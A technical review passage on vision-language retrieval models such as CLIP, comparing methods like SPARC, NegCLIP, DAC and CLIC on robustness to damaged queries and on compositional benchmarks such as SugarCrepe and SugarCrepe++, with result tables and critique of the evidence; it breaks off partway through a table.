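Their method, SPARC, keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small network to adjust the embedding of a damaged query. For a query embedding *z*, the network *h* proposes a correction. SPARC removes the part of the correction that points along *z*, adds the rest and rescales to length 1:

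$$g(z)=\frac{z+r}{\lVert z+r\rVert},\qquad r=h(z)-\big(h(z)\cdot z\big)\,z$$

It then mixes 60% of the result with 40% of the original embedding and rescales again. In two dimensions, if $z=(1,0)$ and the network proposes $(0.5,0.4)$, only $(0,0.4)$ is kept. Adding it to $z$ turns the embedding by 22 degrees, and the mixing reduces this to 13. Training moves the adjusted embedding towards CLIP's embedding of the undamaged photograph or caption.

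RVSE, one of the rival methods, is trained with positive augmentation, which uses images and captions altered without changing their meaning. TCR, another rival, uses test-time adaptation to spread out the query embeddings and bring them closer to the collection. The table gives Recall@1 for finding captions on Flickr30K, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and photographs with a rectangle in the centre.

| Model | Complete | 25% covered | 50% covered | 75% covered |
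|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 79.3% | 54.1% | 36.7% | 17.5% |
| RVSE | 78.8% | 55.1% | 30.3% | 10.9% |
| TCR | 79.1% | 62.2% | 43.0% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 78.0% | 66.0% | 52.4% | 29.0% |
| SPARC | 80.4% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 30.2% |

On Flickr30K, RVSE beat frozen CLIP by one point when a quarter of the photograph was covered, but fell well below it when half was covered. This is odd, because Mao and colleagues trained all the trainable methods on half-covered photographs. On COCO, RVSE beat frozen CLIP at every level of coverage (19.2% against 15.0% with half covered). Training with augmentation can therefore leave a model less robust than the one it started from, but it doesn't always.

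The fine-tuned CLIP also trained on half-covered photographs and shortened captions, so its 66.0% combines the effects of extra training on Flickr30K and positive augmentation. The comparison doesn't include a version fine-tuned on complete photographs, which would separate the two. Still, fine-tuning with simple augmentation accounts for 11.9 of the 16.8 points by which SPARC beats frozen CLIP when a quarter of the photograph is covered. SPARC's lead over the fine-tuned model shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.1 when the rectangle is in a random place, and to 0.1 when it covers half the photograph in the centre, as it did in both models' training.

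### Noise, blur and typing errors

Mao and colleagues then ran the same trained models on the corruptions from Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, with 85 settings for images and 60 for captions. This is a harder test for SPARC and the fine-tuned CLIP, which had been trained with grey rectangles, not noise or blur. It is less strict for captions, because deleting words is one of the 16 types of text damage. The drops below are relative to each model's score on complete Flickr30K queries.

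| Model | Damaged photographs | Drop (points) | Damaged captions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 57.8% | 21.5 | 40.7% | 18.2 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 59.6% | 18.4 | 45.4% | 17.1 |
| TCR | 63.1% | 16.0 | 43.5% | 18.2 |
| RVSE | 68.0% | 10.8 | 47.2% | 16.9 |
| SPARC | 68.1% | 12.3 | 50.3% | 17.1 |

RVSE does worst of the five models on heavily covered photographs but almost ties for first place under noise, blur and the other corruptions. It trails SPARC by about one photograph in a thousand and loses the fewest points from its clean score. The fine-tuned CLIP gained 11.9 points over frozen CLIP with a quarter of the photograph covered, but only 1.8 under these corruptions. That fits Hendrycks and Dietterich's warning that a network can become robust to one kind of damage and no other. SPARC was trained on the same rectangles as the fine-tuned CLIP, yet it gained 10.3 points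 under the corruptions. It is unclear why a small network on top of a frozen CLIP transfers so much better than full fine-tuning, and the result is worth replicating independently.

With damaged photographs as queries, SPARC scores 10.3 points above frozen CLIP, but with complete photographs it scores only 1.1 points higher, so nearly all of the gain comes from losing less to the damage. With captions, SPARC gains 9.6 points under damage and 8.5 without it, so most of that gain comes from better search in general. On COCO, the caption gain is 8.3 points in both conditions, so SPARC improves the search without reducing the loss from damaged text. TCR's caption gain on Flickr30K is also the same in both conditions, at 2.8 points. Across the five models, the drop from damaged captions varies by only 1.3 points, compared with 10.7 for damaged photographs.

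HiMo-CLIP, another model in the comparison, is closer to MosaiCLIP because it tries to capture the hierarchical structure of captions. Its Recall@1 was 66.3% for complete captions, compared with 58.9% for frozen CLIP, and 46.1% for damaged captions, compared with 40.7%. For damaged photographs it scored 57.2%, slightly below frozen CLIP's 57.8%. HiMo-CLIP therefore improved on captions without improving on damaged photographs, though it is only a loose parallel to NegCLIP because it isn't trained on the same false captions.

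All these figures are averages, which may hide a few very harmful corruptions. The trained models also learned from the training portion of the dataset they were tested on, which gave them an advantage over frozen CLIP that might not hold on different photographs.

### Why the nearest wrong caption wins

The first section's worked example assumed that blur would lower an image's similarity to its true caption without changing its similarity to the near-miss caption. Mao and colleagues measured something close to this in frozen CLIP. They took photographs that CLIP had matched correctly and covered more and more of the background while keeping an annotated object visible. On both Flickr30K and COCO, and for both a mid-sized and a larger CLIP model, similarity to the true match fell more than similarity to the hardest wrong match.

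The fall is probably unequal because a photograph's own caption mentions details that the rectangle hides, whereas the nearest wrong caption's score comes from matching the general scene.

When part of an image is covered, CLIP's embedding often still contains the object's category, even if CLIP can no longer find a correct caption. In another test, Mao and colleagues started with 700 Flickr30K photographs for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first and a simple classifier could identify the object's category from CLIP's embedding. With the centre half covered, the classifier still identified the category in 490 of them. For 155 of those 490, almost a third, CLIP no longer ranked a correct caption first. Testing only whether the model could name the object would miss these failures.

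They also ran a small compositional test on 400 damaged photographs, each with a correct caption and a distractor. Half of the distractors are about attributes and half are about relations. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Photograph | Frozen CLIP | SPARC's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.0% | Not compared here |
| Partly covered, relevant detail visible | 71.0% | 9.5 |
| Partly covered, relevant detail hidden | 54.5% | 1.5 |

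The result in the last row is expected, since no method can recover a detail that is no longer in the picture. The middle row is more worrying because CLIP's accuracy falls by 15 points even though the detail that distinguishes the two captions is still visible. This supports the suspicion raised in the first section that near-miss distinctions are fragile when images are damaged. Running NegCLIP and an ordinary fine-tuned CLIP on these 400 pairs would show whether near-miss training widens the margin enough to preserve accuracy when part of the image is covered.

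### A hard-negative term for damaged queries

SPARC itself contains a small test of hard negatives under damage. One of its loss terms uses the margin between the best true match and the hardest wrong match in the batch:

$$m(q)=\max_{j\ \text{true}}q\cdot y_j-\max_{j\ \text{wrong}}q\cdot y_j$$

Here *q* is the embedding of a damaged query and the $y_j$ are the embeddings of undamaged candidates. If the margin is positive before SPARC's adjustment and smaller afterwards, the loss adds the decrease divided by the temperature, 0.07. For example, if the adjustment raises the true match's similarity from 0.30 to 0.33 and the hardest wrong candidate's from 0.28 to 0.32, the margin shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.14.

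Mao and colleagues trained versions with and without this term, and with and without the mixing step. The table averages results over nine kinds of masking and word deletion on Flickr30K. "Matches lost" is the share of frozen CLIP's correct results that the adjustment makes wrong, and "errors fixed" is the share of its wrong results that it corrects.

| Version | Recall@1 | Matches lost | Errors fixed |
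|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.33% | 7.00% | 22.84% |
| Mixing only | 44.73% | 5.80% | 22.84% |
| Hard-negative term only | 44.99% | 5.30% | 22.88% |
| Both | 45.17% | 5.00% | 22.99% |

The term adds 0.7 points without mixing and 0.4 with it. On COCO, it adds 0.4 and 0.3. These gains are probably real, since they exceed the variation over three training runs (standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.14 points), but they are much smaller than the 12-point gap between the complete method and frozen CLIP, which averages 33.24%. Nearly all of the term's benefit comes from preserving matches that CLIP already had, because the term is designed to be zero for any query whose margin starts out negative.

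This is weak evidence about near-miss captions in general, because the negatives are ordinary captions and photographs from a batch of 512 images, with no edited words. The loss term also trains only the small adjusting network, so it can't change how CLIP's encoders represent attributes or relations.

### Choosing which photographs to damage

The remaining two studies test models that generate text, and both use augmentation without negatives. *VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for finding the photographs on which corruption does the most harm, so that researchers can augment only those. This is similar to searching for hard negatives, except that the tool looks for hard positive examples.

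In the main case study, an expert examined how the model BLIP-2 captions COCO photographs with artificial snow added. The captions were worst at severity 4 and partly recovered at severity 5, another case in which stronger corruption did less harm. At severity 4, the number of captions that mentioned a relation between objects rose from 3,777 to 3,938, and the error rate for those relations rose from 57.9% to 72.4%. One group of errors involved indoor scenes, such as a photograph in which BLIP-2 mistook a bathtub for a sink.

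The expert picked 132 photographs from this group and similar street scenes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 on snowy versions of them and tested it on 1,000 other photographs with the same snow added. The scores measure overlap with captions written by people. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words, and CIDEr gives more weight to informative words.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
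|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3034 | 1.0419 |
| 4,000 snowy photographs | 0.3113 | 1.0797 |
| 132 at random | 0.3142 | 1.0779 |
| 132 with the highest error rates | 0.3163 | 1.0754 |
| 132 chosen with the tool | 0.3173 | 1.0813 |

The chosen photographs did best, but 132 random ones gave 78% of the gain in BLEU-4 and 91% of the gain in CIDEr. Choosing the photographs therefore adds little, and with 1,000 test photographs the difference could be noise. The comparison also has no model fine-tuned on clean photographs. Any fine-tuning on COCO teaches a model to write in the style of COCO's captions, which raises both scores, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from training on snowy photographs. Since the snow was the same in training and testing, the experiment can't show whether the model would also caption foggy photographs better.

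Wang and colleagues cite two earlier methods, RobustMixGen and NAS, as evidence that augmentation makes vision-language models more robust. RobustMixGen is an augmentation method for models facing distribution shift. NAS improved results on Winoground and VALSE by altering image patches. Both benchmarks test compositional understanding on undamaged photographs, so these gains don't show that NAS makes models more robust to corruptions such as snow or blur.

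### Giving the model a second source

Training data for text-generating models usually puts the answer in the picture and keeps it out of the question, so that the model has to look. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, argue that this leaves the model with nothing to fall back on when the picture is bad. They split the information that an image $X_V$ and a text $X_T$ carry about an answer *Y* into four parts:

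$$I(X_V,X_T;Y)=R+U_V+U_T+S$$

*R* is the information that both sources contain, $U_V$ and $U_T$ are the information that only the image or only the text contains, and *S* is the information that emerges only from the two together. If a photograph of a skunk is paired with the question "What animal is this?", the answer belongs to $U_V$. Adding the caption "A skunk crosses a lawn" to the question moves the answer to *R*.

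Their method has a model caption the training images and adds the captions to the training text. They fine-tuned three SmolVLM models, with 256 million to 2 billion parameters, and two LLaVA-OneVision models, with 4 and 8 billion. They trained three versions of each model, with captions added to none, 25% or 50% of the examples. The version without added captions is a proper control because it received only plain fine-tuning.

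For the corruption test, Ryan and colleagues used GQA, a set of questions about photographs. They added three kinds of noise to the images, or inserted, deleted and replaced characters in the questions, at five severities. They measured the change in accuracy as a share of the clean score, which is relative robustness minus 1. Models trained with captions generally kept more of their accuracy than the control, and mild image noise occasionally raised it. The result for text is less clear, because Ryan and colleagues report better stability under both kinds of corruption but also describe a trade-off in which these models struggle with corrupted text.

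A second test points to the same trade-off. It uses HallusionBench, which contains misleading or ambiguous pictures and questions, and sorts a model's mistakes by whether the image, the language or both caused them. These are the changes relative to the control:

| Models and share captioned | Image errors | Language errors | Mixed errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, 25% | −23.6% | +9.5% | +30.3% | +2.7% |
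| SmolVLM, 50% | −38.3% | +15.2% | +42.9% | +4.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 25% | −34.4% | +2.9% | +23.1% | +2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 50% | −6.5% | −6.8% | +4.8% | +2.5% |

When the text contains more information, the models depend less on the image, so misleading images do less harm and misleading text usually does more. The effect doesn't grow steadily with the number of captions. In the larger models, most of the reduction in image errors disappeared when the share of captioned examples doubled.

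The explanation based on shared information is less well supported than the results. Ryan and colleagues checked it by estimating *R* on a dataset of memes before and after adding text. On the validation set, captions from the 2-billion-parameter SmolVLM raised the estimate by 40%, but random text raised it by 42%. On the test set, the increases were 50% and 31%. Captions from a much larger model raised it clearly more than random text on both sets. With a small captioning model, much of the measured increase may therefore come from the estimator rather than the captions' content.

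Relative measures also hide large changes in ordinary performance, in both directions. With half the examples captioned, the smallest SmolVLM fell from 38.4% to 25.3% on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, while the largest LLaVA-OneVision rose from 16.7% to 35.0% on mathematical questions about images. In a separate experiment on hateful memes, Ryan and colleagues raised the share of captioned examples ten percentage points at a time. Stability tended to improve until every example had a caption, at which point they report a catastrophic change of −4.07. Under their formula, accuracy can't fall by more than 1, or 100%. If the figure is instead a percentage, the loss is only about 4%, which is too small to fit that description.

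## Checking for test shortcuts and oversensitivity to rewording

The case for NegCLIP, DAC and similar models rests mostly on tests in which a model must score a true caption above a slightly altered, false one. High scores on these tests can be misleading because a model may be able to spot the false captions as odd sentences without using the image, and because a model that learns to reject them may also reject rewordings of the true caption that keep its meaning.

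### Odd sentences give the answer away

Older compositional tests such as ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList make false captions by swapping, replacing or shuffling words, so these captions contain the same kind of nonsense as NegCLIP's training captions. Examples include "Empty zebras" and "Sheep is hardwood".

In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model can do on these tests without the image. They used two text-only models, one that scores how plausible a statement is (Vera) and one that scores its grammar. For each pair of captions, the higher-scoring one counted as the model's answer. On nine of ten tasks from the older tests, these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

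A model fine-tuned on similar nonsense can therefore do well on these tests just by learning to reject broken sentences.

### How SugarCrepe removed the cues

SugarCrepe, the source of many of the scores in earlier sections, was a response to this problem. Hsieh and colleagues made its false captions in three steps:

1. **Write.** ChatGPT replaces, swaps or adds an object, attribute or relation in a COCO caption, with instructions to keep the sentence sensible and grammatical.
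2. **Check.** People compare the new caption with the image and discard it if it is still true. For example, changing "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" to "a man and a girl" may not make it false.
3. **Balance.** A program subtracts the false caption's plausibility score from the true caption's, and does the same for grammar. It sorts the pairs into a grid by these two gaps and keeps equal numbers from each cell and its mirror image.

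Suppose the true caption scores 0.3 higher than the false one on plausibility and 0.1 higher on grammar in 50 pairs, and lower by the same amounts in eight. The program keeps eight pairs of each kind, so the more plausible caption in those pairs is equally likely to be true or false. On the final 7,512 pairs, both text-only models score between 49% and 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Hsieh and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO with different kinds of false captions. They compared the models' results on SugarCrepe with those on a version of the older tests that they rebuilt from COCO captions.

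| Training | Older test, replacements | Older test, swaps | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 71.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.1% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| With replacement negatives | 94.5% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 74.9% |
| With swap negatives | 82.9% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

On the older replacement test, the version of NegCLIP trained on replacements scores 94.5%, close to the human score of 95.3%. It closes 96% of the gap between plain fine-tuning and human performance on that test, but only 25% on SugarCrepe's replacements. None of the NegCLIP-style models gains more than 10 points on SugarCrepe, and the best score on swaps is 23 points below the human score.

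The 10-point limit is relative to plain fine-tuning on the same images. The best model scores 13 points higher than the original CLIP on swaps, but plain fine-tuning accounts for more than half of that gain.

Two other results point to shortcuts. Training with negated captions raised the score on the older negation test from 61.2% to 99.5% but hardly changed the other scores, presumably because "no" or "not" was enough to identify a false caption. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason. The model trained on replacements also improved from 63.0% to 88.2% at rejecting shuffled captions, although it had not trained on any. Training on replaced words is unlikely to teach word order, so the model had probably learned to recognize broken sentences.

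Still, shortcuts may not fully explain why the gains are smaller on SugarCrepe. The training captions came from the same program as the older test's captions, so the older test was also closer to the training data. SugarCrepe may also have its own cues, since people wrote its true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that balancing plausibility and grammar may not remove every artifact.

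A larger model doesn't solve the problem with swaps. A CLIP-type model with 2.5 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as ViT-B/32, scored 96.7% when the false caption replaced an object, against 90.9% for the smaller model. When the false caption swapped two objects, the larger model scored 62.2% and the smaller one 61.4%.

SugarCrepe tests only whether a model can choose the right caption for an image. *Bivlc* (Miranda, Salaberria and Agirre, 2024) adds a generated image for each false caption, so a model also has to choose the right image for each caption.

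### Two true captions and one false one

Even a test without odd sentences can't show whether a model accepts a harmless rewording. Kamath and colleagues therefore added hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true, to two older tests. Their set has 56,191 examples, each with an original caption, a false one and a hard positive, for a total of 112,382 test captions besides the originals.

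The replacement test uses manually written synonyms for 14 relations and 24 attributes. For example, "cutting board next to pan" is reworded as "cutting board near pan", while the false caption is "cutting board far from pan". In the swap test, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", while the false caption is "the open cat and the crouched door".

Write *c* for the original caption, *n* for the false one, *p* for the reworded one and *s* for a caption's similarity to the image. The usual score counts an example as correct if $s(c)>s(n)$. The stricter score requires both true captions to beat the false one:

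$$s(c)>s(n)\quad\text{and}\quad s(p)>s(n)$$

Brittleness is the share of examples in which the false caption falls between the two true ones:

$$s(c)>s(n)>s(p)\quad\text{or}\quad s(p)>s(n)>s(c)$$

Random guessing gives 50% on the usual score and 33.3% on the stricter one, with a brittleness of 33.3%. In the remaining third of cases, the false caption scores higher than both true ones.

The first section gave two of CLIP's scores for a photograph of brown grass. The full example adds a reworded caption and two fine-tuned models:

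| Caption | CLIP | DAC | Trained with hard positives too |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "Blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "Chestnut grass" (reworded) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP fails the usual test because it scores the false caption, with "blue", above the true one, with "brown". DAC, which is trained on false captions with replaced words, passes that test but fails the stricter one because it scores "chestnut", which is also true, below "blue". Both models count as brittle here because each ranks only one true caption above the false one, "brown" for DAC and "chestnut" for CLIP. Only the model trained with both hard negatives and hard positives ranks both true captions above the false one.

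### What the larger drop means

The table gives results for the whole replacement test. The first three score columns are from Kamath and colleagues, and the last is calculated from those columns.

| Model | Original beats false | Both true captions beat false | Brittleness | Reworded beats false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 55% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% | 57% |
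| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% | 52% |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9% | 55.9% | 32.5% | 57% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 50% |

With DAC-LLM, the original caption beat the false one in 87.6% of the examples, but the original and reworded captions both beat it in only 48.9%. The difference, 38.7%, is the share in which only the original caption won, and it accounts for nearly all of the model's 40.1% brittleness. In the other 1.4%, only the reworded caption won, so the reworded caption beat the false one in 50.3% of the examples overall.

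DAC-LLM drops 38.7 points, much more than CLIP's 14.9, but its stricter score is still higher. The false caption beats both true ones in 30% of examples for CLIP and only 11% for DAC-LLM. So overall, fine-tuning mostly turned examples with two mistakes into examples with one, which raises brittleness even though total mistakes fall.

Of the seven fine-tuned models that Kamath and colleagues tested, five also beat CLIP on the stricter score for replacements and six did for swaps. Brittleness was higher than CLIP's in ten of the 14 comparisons and lower in four, though in one of those four the difference was only 0.1 points. So a model with a larger drop or higher brittleness isn't necessarily worse overall.

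The last column is more worrying. DAC-LLM is 26 points more accurate than CLIP with the original wording. When one word is replaced with a synonym, as in "chestnut grass", it is about five points less accurate than CLIP and no better than guessing, so its high test score wouldn't help someone searching with that wording.

DAC-LLM looks much better on the swap test. It scores 72.0% with the two phrases in their original order and, by the same arithmetic, 71.8% with the order reversed. CLIP scores about 60% in both cases. Reversing the order therefore leaves DAC-LLM's improvement on swaps almost unchanged, even though its training captions contained replacements, not swaps.

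About 81% of the replacement test's attribute examples swap a common colour word for a rarer one, such as "ebony" for "black" or "sapphire" for "blue", and some of the test's English is strange ("ingesting woman" for "eating woman"). A model might therefore give unusual words low scores whether or not it had learned to detect edits. But people got 97% of a sample right, and CLIP was about as accurate with reworded attributes as with reworded relations, so rare words alone don't explain why DAC-LLM fell below CLIP.

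### Does the training teach a model to detect edits?

Kamath and colleagues attribute the oversensitivity to the shortcut described in the first section. If every edited caption in training is false, a model can learn to give edited captions low scores.

The average similarities in the replacement test fit this account:

| Model | Original | False | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.229 |
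| DAC-LLM | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Trained with hard positives too | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.231 |

DAC-LLM lowers the similarity scores of reworded captions slightly more than those of false ones, so it evidently isn't separating them by meaning. It also lowers the originals' scores by 0.074. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change a ranking, but it would matter to anyone who uses a fixed similarity threshold, for example to filter mismatched pairs out of web data.

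Kamath and colleagues also argue that the oversensitivity transfers between kinds of edit, but their evidence for this is weaker. Models trained on replacements have an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, only 1.5 points above CLIP's 21.7%. Models trained on swaps average 20.7% on replacements, 2.5 points below CLIP's 23.2%. If training taught a model to penalize edits of every kind, both figures should be clearly higher than CLIP's.

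The swap test may be poorly suited to detecting this effect, because neither order of "the crouched cat and the open door" looks more edited than the other. The results still support the narrower claim that training on replaced words can make a model penalize them, sometimes severely, but there is little sign that it makes the model penalize all edits.

Even the narrower effect could cause problems with damaged captions. A typing error changes one word and leaves the meaning intact, so "brown grsas" resembles a hard positive. A model that gives low scores to captions with one unexpected word might reject the misspelled caption more often than CLIP does. Kamath and colleagues used correctly spelled captions and undamaged photographs, so they did not test whether this happens.

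### Training on hard positives as well

The obvious remedy is to also train on edited captions that are still true, called hard positives. Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to reword COCO captions, either by replacing a word with a synonym or by swapping the phrases on either side of "and". They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 591,753 original captions, each with one hard positive and one hard negative, for a total of 1,775,259 captions.

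The loss has three parts. The ordinary contrastive loss covers the whole batch, a second term trains the model to match each image more closely to its original caption than to the false one, and a third keeps the original and reworded captions close together. Training took about three hours on four A100 GPUs.

To find the right balance, they kept the hard-positive term fixed and varied the weight of the hard-negative term. These are the results on replacements:

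| Weight of hard negatives | Original beats false | Both true captions beat false | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard positives only) | 58.5% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 56.9% | 16.4% |
| 0.75 | 68.2% | 57.6% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |

At full weight, the mixture reaches 58.0% on the stricter score, the highest in the table, with a brittleness of 16.9%. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, it scores 4.9 points lower with the original captions and, by the earlier calculation, 5.4 points higher with the reworded ones (63.9% versus 58.5%).

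The top row shows why brittleness alone is not enough to judge a model. Training only on hard positives gives the lowest brittleness, but the false caption scores higher than both true ones in 34% of the examples, more often than with unmodified CLIP. A model that gave every edited caption the same score as the original would have almost no brittleness, but it couldn't distinguish true captions from false ones.

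Adding hard positives made less difference on swaps. The stricter score rose from 60.5% to 61.1%, and brittleness fell from 25.1% to 22.9%, still above CLIP's 21.7%. On the replacement test, all of the improvement came from attributes, where the stricter score rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. For relations, it fell from 52.6% to 51.9%. Llama 2 tended to replace objects and attributes and rarely reworded relations, but generating more reworded relations didn't make a significant difference.

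The benefit also seems to be limited to the kind of rewording in the training data. These are the results of training with both hard positives and hard negatives, but only of one type:

| Edits in training | Replacements: stricter score | Replacements: brittleness | Swaps: stricter score | Swaps: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 51.6% | 18.6% | 61.9% | 21.2% |
| Replacements only | 59.0% | 17.8% | 55.6% | 26.5% |
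| Both | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |

The model trained only on replacements is more brittle on swaps than the original CLIP. The model trained only on swaps is less brittle than CLIP on replacements, but probably not because of its hard positives. CREPE-Swap, an existing model trained on false swaps without hard positives, scores almost as well on replacements (50.4% on the stricter score, with a brittleness of 19.8%). So there is no clear evidence that learning to ignore one kind of harmless edit helps with another. Handling typing errors would presumably require training on typing errors.

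Training on looser paraphrases gives mixed results. Brittleness on replacements was 39.9% for SVLC and 29.8% for a version also trained on full paraphrases of each caption. Kamath and colleagues write that the paraphrases significantly increase oversensitivity, but their figures for replacements show a decrease. However, adding the paraphrases lowered the usual score from 76.6% to 64.3% on replacements and from 72.4% to 56.5% on swaps.

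### SugarCrepe++ and freer rewordings

A fixed list of synonyms covers only a few of the ways people reword a sentence. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, used the language model Mistral 7B to write a second true caption for 4,757 SugarCrepe examples. For a picture of a tractor and two boats "beside the water", the new caption puts the boats first and has them "located next to the water", while the false caption says "far from the water". A second copy of Mistral checked that the meaning was the same, and two people corrected the remaining errors.

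The main score again requires both true captions to score higher than the false one. Dumpala and colleagues also tested the text encoder without an image. The encoder passes if it rates the two true captions as more similar to each other than either is to the false one. When the false caption swaps two objects, CLIP passes only 19.7% of the time, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people pass 96.7% of the time. The false caption contains nearly the same words as the original, and CLIP's text encoder gives this overlap more weight than the meaning.

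When an image was included, NegCLIP scored higher than CLIP in four of the five SugarCrepe++ categories. For swapped attributes, the score rose from 45.2% to 58.0%. The exception was replaced relations, where NegCLIP scored four points above CLIP on SugarCrepe but four points below it on SugarCrepe++, because SugarCrepe++ also requires the reworded caption to score above the incorrect one. Dumpala and colleagues write that SVLC also improves on CLIP, but in their results with images, SVLC scores lower than CLIP in four of the five categories.

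Some models improved without training aimed at compositional tests. ViLT, an older model that processes image and text together, raised its score on swapped attributes in SugarCrepe++ from 52.2% to 73.4% after fine-tuning for caption retrieval on COCO. SugarCrepe++ is built from COCO, so part of this gain may come from familiar images and captions. The same applies to NegCLIP, which was also trained on COCO.

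### Later replications

Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested the published models on both SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. All the models below start from CLIP ViT-B/32, and CLIC is their own method.

| Model | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe++, replacements | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
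| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 56.4% |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0% | 73.5% | 69.6% | 43.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| CLIC | 84.8% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 61.5% |

These results are worse for DAC-LLM than those of the hard-positive study. Of the models in the table, it has the best SugarCrepe score on replacements but the worst SugarCrepe++ score, almost 16 points below CLIP's. On swaps, it does no better than guessing. It did well on the swap test by Kamath and colleagues, but there the reworded caption had the same words in a different order. The rewordings in SugarCrepe++ also change the words, and DAC-LLM seems unable to handle that.

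But not every model trained on false captions fails as DAC-LLM does. NegCLIP is about level with CLIP on replacements and almost 11 points better on swaps. TripletCLIP gains four points on replacements and loses two on swaps. *No Hard Negatives Required* reported a similar pattern in 2026. In its tests, CE-CLIP scored 87.0% on SugarCrepe's replacements but only 56.5% on the SugarCrepe++ version, where NegCLIP stayed within half a point of CLIP.

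CLIC gives each image several true captions as well as a false one. It builds a training example in three steps:

1. **Join.** It places two random photographs side by side and joins one sentence from each of their captions, such as "A brown dog holds a frisbee. A red bus waits at a stop."
2. **Reword.** It makes three more true captions, one by reversing the two sentences and two by joining other sentences from the same captions.
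3. **Falsify.** It swaps two words of the same kind between the sentences, which could give "A red dog holds a frisbee. A brown bus waits at a stop."

An added loss term pulls together the embeddings of the first caption and its reversed version. When Peleg and colleagues added these parts one at a time, the false caption improved the SugarCrepe score but not the SugarCrepe++ score. Adding the extra true captions and the loss term improved SugarCrepe++ significantly and slightly lowered SugarCrepe. This agrees with the trade-off Kamath and colleagues found in a quite different set-up.

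The version of CLIC in the table scores slightly worse than CLIP on the text-only part of SugarCrepe++ (57.6% against 60.5% on replacements), although a version trained on COCO scores much better (79.4%). CLIC also trains only the text encoder, so it can't change how the model represents a blurred photograph.

In another small replication, the bachelor's thesis *Beyond Coarse-Grained Matching in Video-Text Retrieval*, Lytovka (2025) fine-tuned the video model X-CLIP on a fifth of a captioned video dataset. Using more hard negatives per caption increased brittleness for nouns and adjectives but reduced it for verbs. Adding hard positives written by a language model lowered brittleness slightly for everything except prepositions. The measurements are rough because Lytovka made the test captions by automatic word substitution, which produced captions meant to be true such as "a man is picture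 how a square knot looks like".

(*Brittleness* has another meaning in some of this literature. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, it is the change in search results after a query is reworded, divided by how far the query's embedding moved. A model can therefore be brittle in that sense without ever ranking a false caption above a true one.)

Extra true captions may be enough without any false ones. SigLIP fine-tuned with the noun-phrase method from *No Hard Negatives Required* scored 79.7% on SugarCrepe++ replacements and 55.2% on swaps. Plain fine-tuning of the same model on the same data gave 73.5% and 49.8%, so extra training or better data doesn't explain the gain.

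This gain was much smaller in a text-generating model. The original SigLIP and the researchers' own version scored 63.5% and 69.9% on SugarCrepe++ as stand-alone models, but averaged 68.1% and 69.7% when their image encoders were used inside LLaVA. A language model that processes the caption and the image together seems to make up for most of the original encoder's weakness, but it may introduce a new sensitivity, because its answer can also depend on how the question is phrased. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) therefore tests BLIP, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o on SugarCrepe++ with several wordings of the instruction.

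## Checking for lost classification and retrieval ability

A model can get better at telling similar captions apart but worse at labelling photographs and finding captions, the tasks most people use CLIP for. For example, Peleg and colleagues measured DAC-LLM's ImageNet accuracy at 51.1%, compared with 63.3% for the CLIP model it started from.

### Where the damage comes from

One cause is narrow training data, which can do harm with or without hard negatives. CLIP learned from 400 million varied image-text pairs, and fine-tuning it on 100,000 photographs of everyday scenes does nothing to preserve its ability to recognize aircraft models or flower species. Plain fine-tuning lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 13 points in the TripletCLIP experiments, but by only about one point when Peleg and colleagues trained on a million web images with detailed new captions. They also measured how much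 more harm false captions cause. The retrieval columns below give the share of COCO queries with a correct result in the top five.

| Model | ImageNet | Ten other datasets | Finding captions | Finding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 63.3% | 61.4% | 74.1% | 54.6% |
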